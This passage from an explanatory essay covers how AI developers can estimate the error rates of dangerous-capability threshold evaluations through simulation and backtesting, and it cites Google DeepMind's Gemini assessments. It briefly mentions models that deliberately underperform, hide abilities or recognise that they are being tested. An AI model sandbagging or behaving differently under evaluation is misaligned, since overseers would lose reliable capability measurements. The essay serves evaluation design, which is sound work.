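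When Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold for biological and chemical risks, Google DeepMind at first could not rule out that the model had also reached the critical level. Its rule in such cases is to apply safeguards as if the model might be at that level. It later concluded that the model was not. Gemini 3 Pro was then below the alert threshold, although it scored significantly higher than earlier models on a set of biology benchmarks. Google DeepMind had meanwhile revised its framework to focus on expected real-world harm, so the missing alert doesn't show whether the danger had fallen. The company kept the safeguards on for this area too.

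### Estimating the error rates of the whole procedure

The simple formulas leave out the snapshots, settings, refusals and expert judgments that are part of a real procedure. Before using the procedure, a developer can estimate its error rates, first by simulation and then by trying it on older models.

EPA's rule is that a simulation has to include every step, from the first look at the data to the final decision, and retests in particular. For capability thresholds, it could work like this:

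1. Write the whole procedure as rules that a program can follow, including which snapshot counts and when a confirming test takes place.
2. Choose the model's true position on each of the eight thresholds.
3. Generate results for every task. Drawing them from earlier models' real results preserves the links between similar tasks.
4. Apply the rules, and record the false alarms, missed crossings, confirming tests and days of delay.
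5. Repeat this 10,000 times, then start again with different true positions.

With 10,000 runs, an estimated error rate of 5% is accurate to within about 0.4 percentage points. The runs should include a model exactly at several thresholds, and one that has crossed a single threshold but is far below the rest, like EPA's one leaking well. The developer should also vary how closely the two tests' errors are related, and add a model that underperforms on both tests.

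A second team should check the program. EPA's *Groundwater Monitoring Statistics* records that, after publishing its guidance, the agency found mistakes in some procedures and calculations and issued corrections in August 2010.

A simulation's results depend on its assumptions, and it can't predict what an expert panel will decide. The developer can therefore also run the full procedure on older models whose status nobody now disputes, hiding their names from the evaluators. That status has to come from other evidence, such as much larger tests or long experience of the model in use, because otherwise the trial only checks whether the procedure gives consistent results.

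Models close to a threshold are the most useful test cases, because almost any procedure will get the easy ones right, but there are few such models. If a developer tests 20 models that are below a threshold and gets no false alarms, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as 14%. To show that the procedure misses fewer than 5% of crossings, the developer would need to test 59 models that have crossed the threshold and miss none of them. For the highest thresholds, there may be no model that everyone agrees has crossed.

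Developers can get more cases by setting practice thresholds on harmless skills. They could set a threshold of 40% on a large set of ordinary chemistry problems, use thousands of problems to establish which older models are above it, and then see how often the usual 400-task procedure classifies those models correctly. This would test the cut-offs, the retesting rule and the evaluators' judgment on dozens of models, but not whether the evaluators can bring out a dangerous ability that a model refuses to show. Older models that couldn't recognise a test are also a poor guide to newer ones that can.
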